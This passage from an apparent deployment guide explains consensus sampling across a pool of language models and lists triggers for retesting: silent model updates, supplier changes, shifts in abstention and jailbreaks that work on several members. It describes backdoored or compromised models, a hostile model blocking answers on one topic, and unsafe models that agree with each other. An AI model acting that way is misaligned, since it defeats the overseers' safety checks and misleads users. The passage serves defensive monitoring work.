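A deployer can keep the original guarantee by having the models write a complete plan or program before anything runs. Consensus sampling then treats the plan as one output, and ordinary software carries it out without consulting the models again. This suits tasks whose later steps don't depend on unexpected events, though longer plans will cause more abstentions.

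When the agent does have to react, the tester should judge whole runs. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) measures the total probability of an agent's safe runs, leaving out runs that are far less likely than a typical one of the same length. It counts a run with a malformed tool call as safe because the call never takes effect. As with abstention, a deployer needs to report such runs separately, or an agent that can't do the task will look safe.

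### When to test again

A test describes the pool on the day of the test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the share of compromised agents can change after deployment, as jailbreaks spread between them or an attack on a supplier takes effect. Four events should trigger a new test:

- **A silent model update.** The deployer can store some finished texts and have every model score them each day. A change larger than rounding error suggests that the supplier has altered the model or the way it runs. For downloaded models, a checksum of the weights is a better check. Stored texts won't reveal a new backdoor that affects only other prompts.
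- **A changed supplier.** A sale, a new hosting company or a new base model can give several models a common cause of failure. The deployer should count the shared causes again before running the test.
- **A rise in abstention.** If the company normally abstains on 43% of requests, it should expect about 430 abstentions per 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. More than 480 would be hard to explain by chance if the mix of requests hasn't changed. The company should check each topic separately, because a hostile model can block answers on just one. A sudden fall also needs investigating, since unsafe models that begin to agree with each other make the system answer more often.
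- **A jailbreak that works on several members.** The deployer should try any newly reported jailbreak on every model separately. If it works on more than k − s of them, the assumption behind the guarantee is false for those prompts.

After any of these events, the company should send the affected requests to the trusted model or a person until the pool passes the test. It should run the test even if the pool is abstaining at its normal rate, because in the simulation in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, losing the safe majority barely changed how often consensus sampling abstained.
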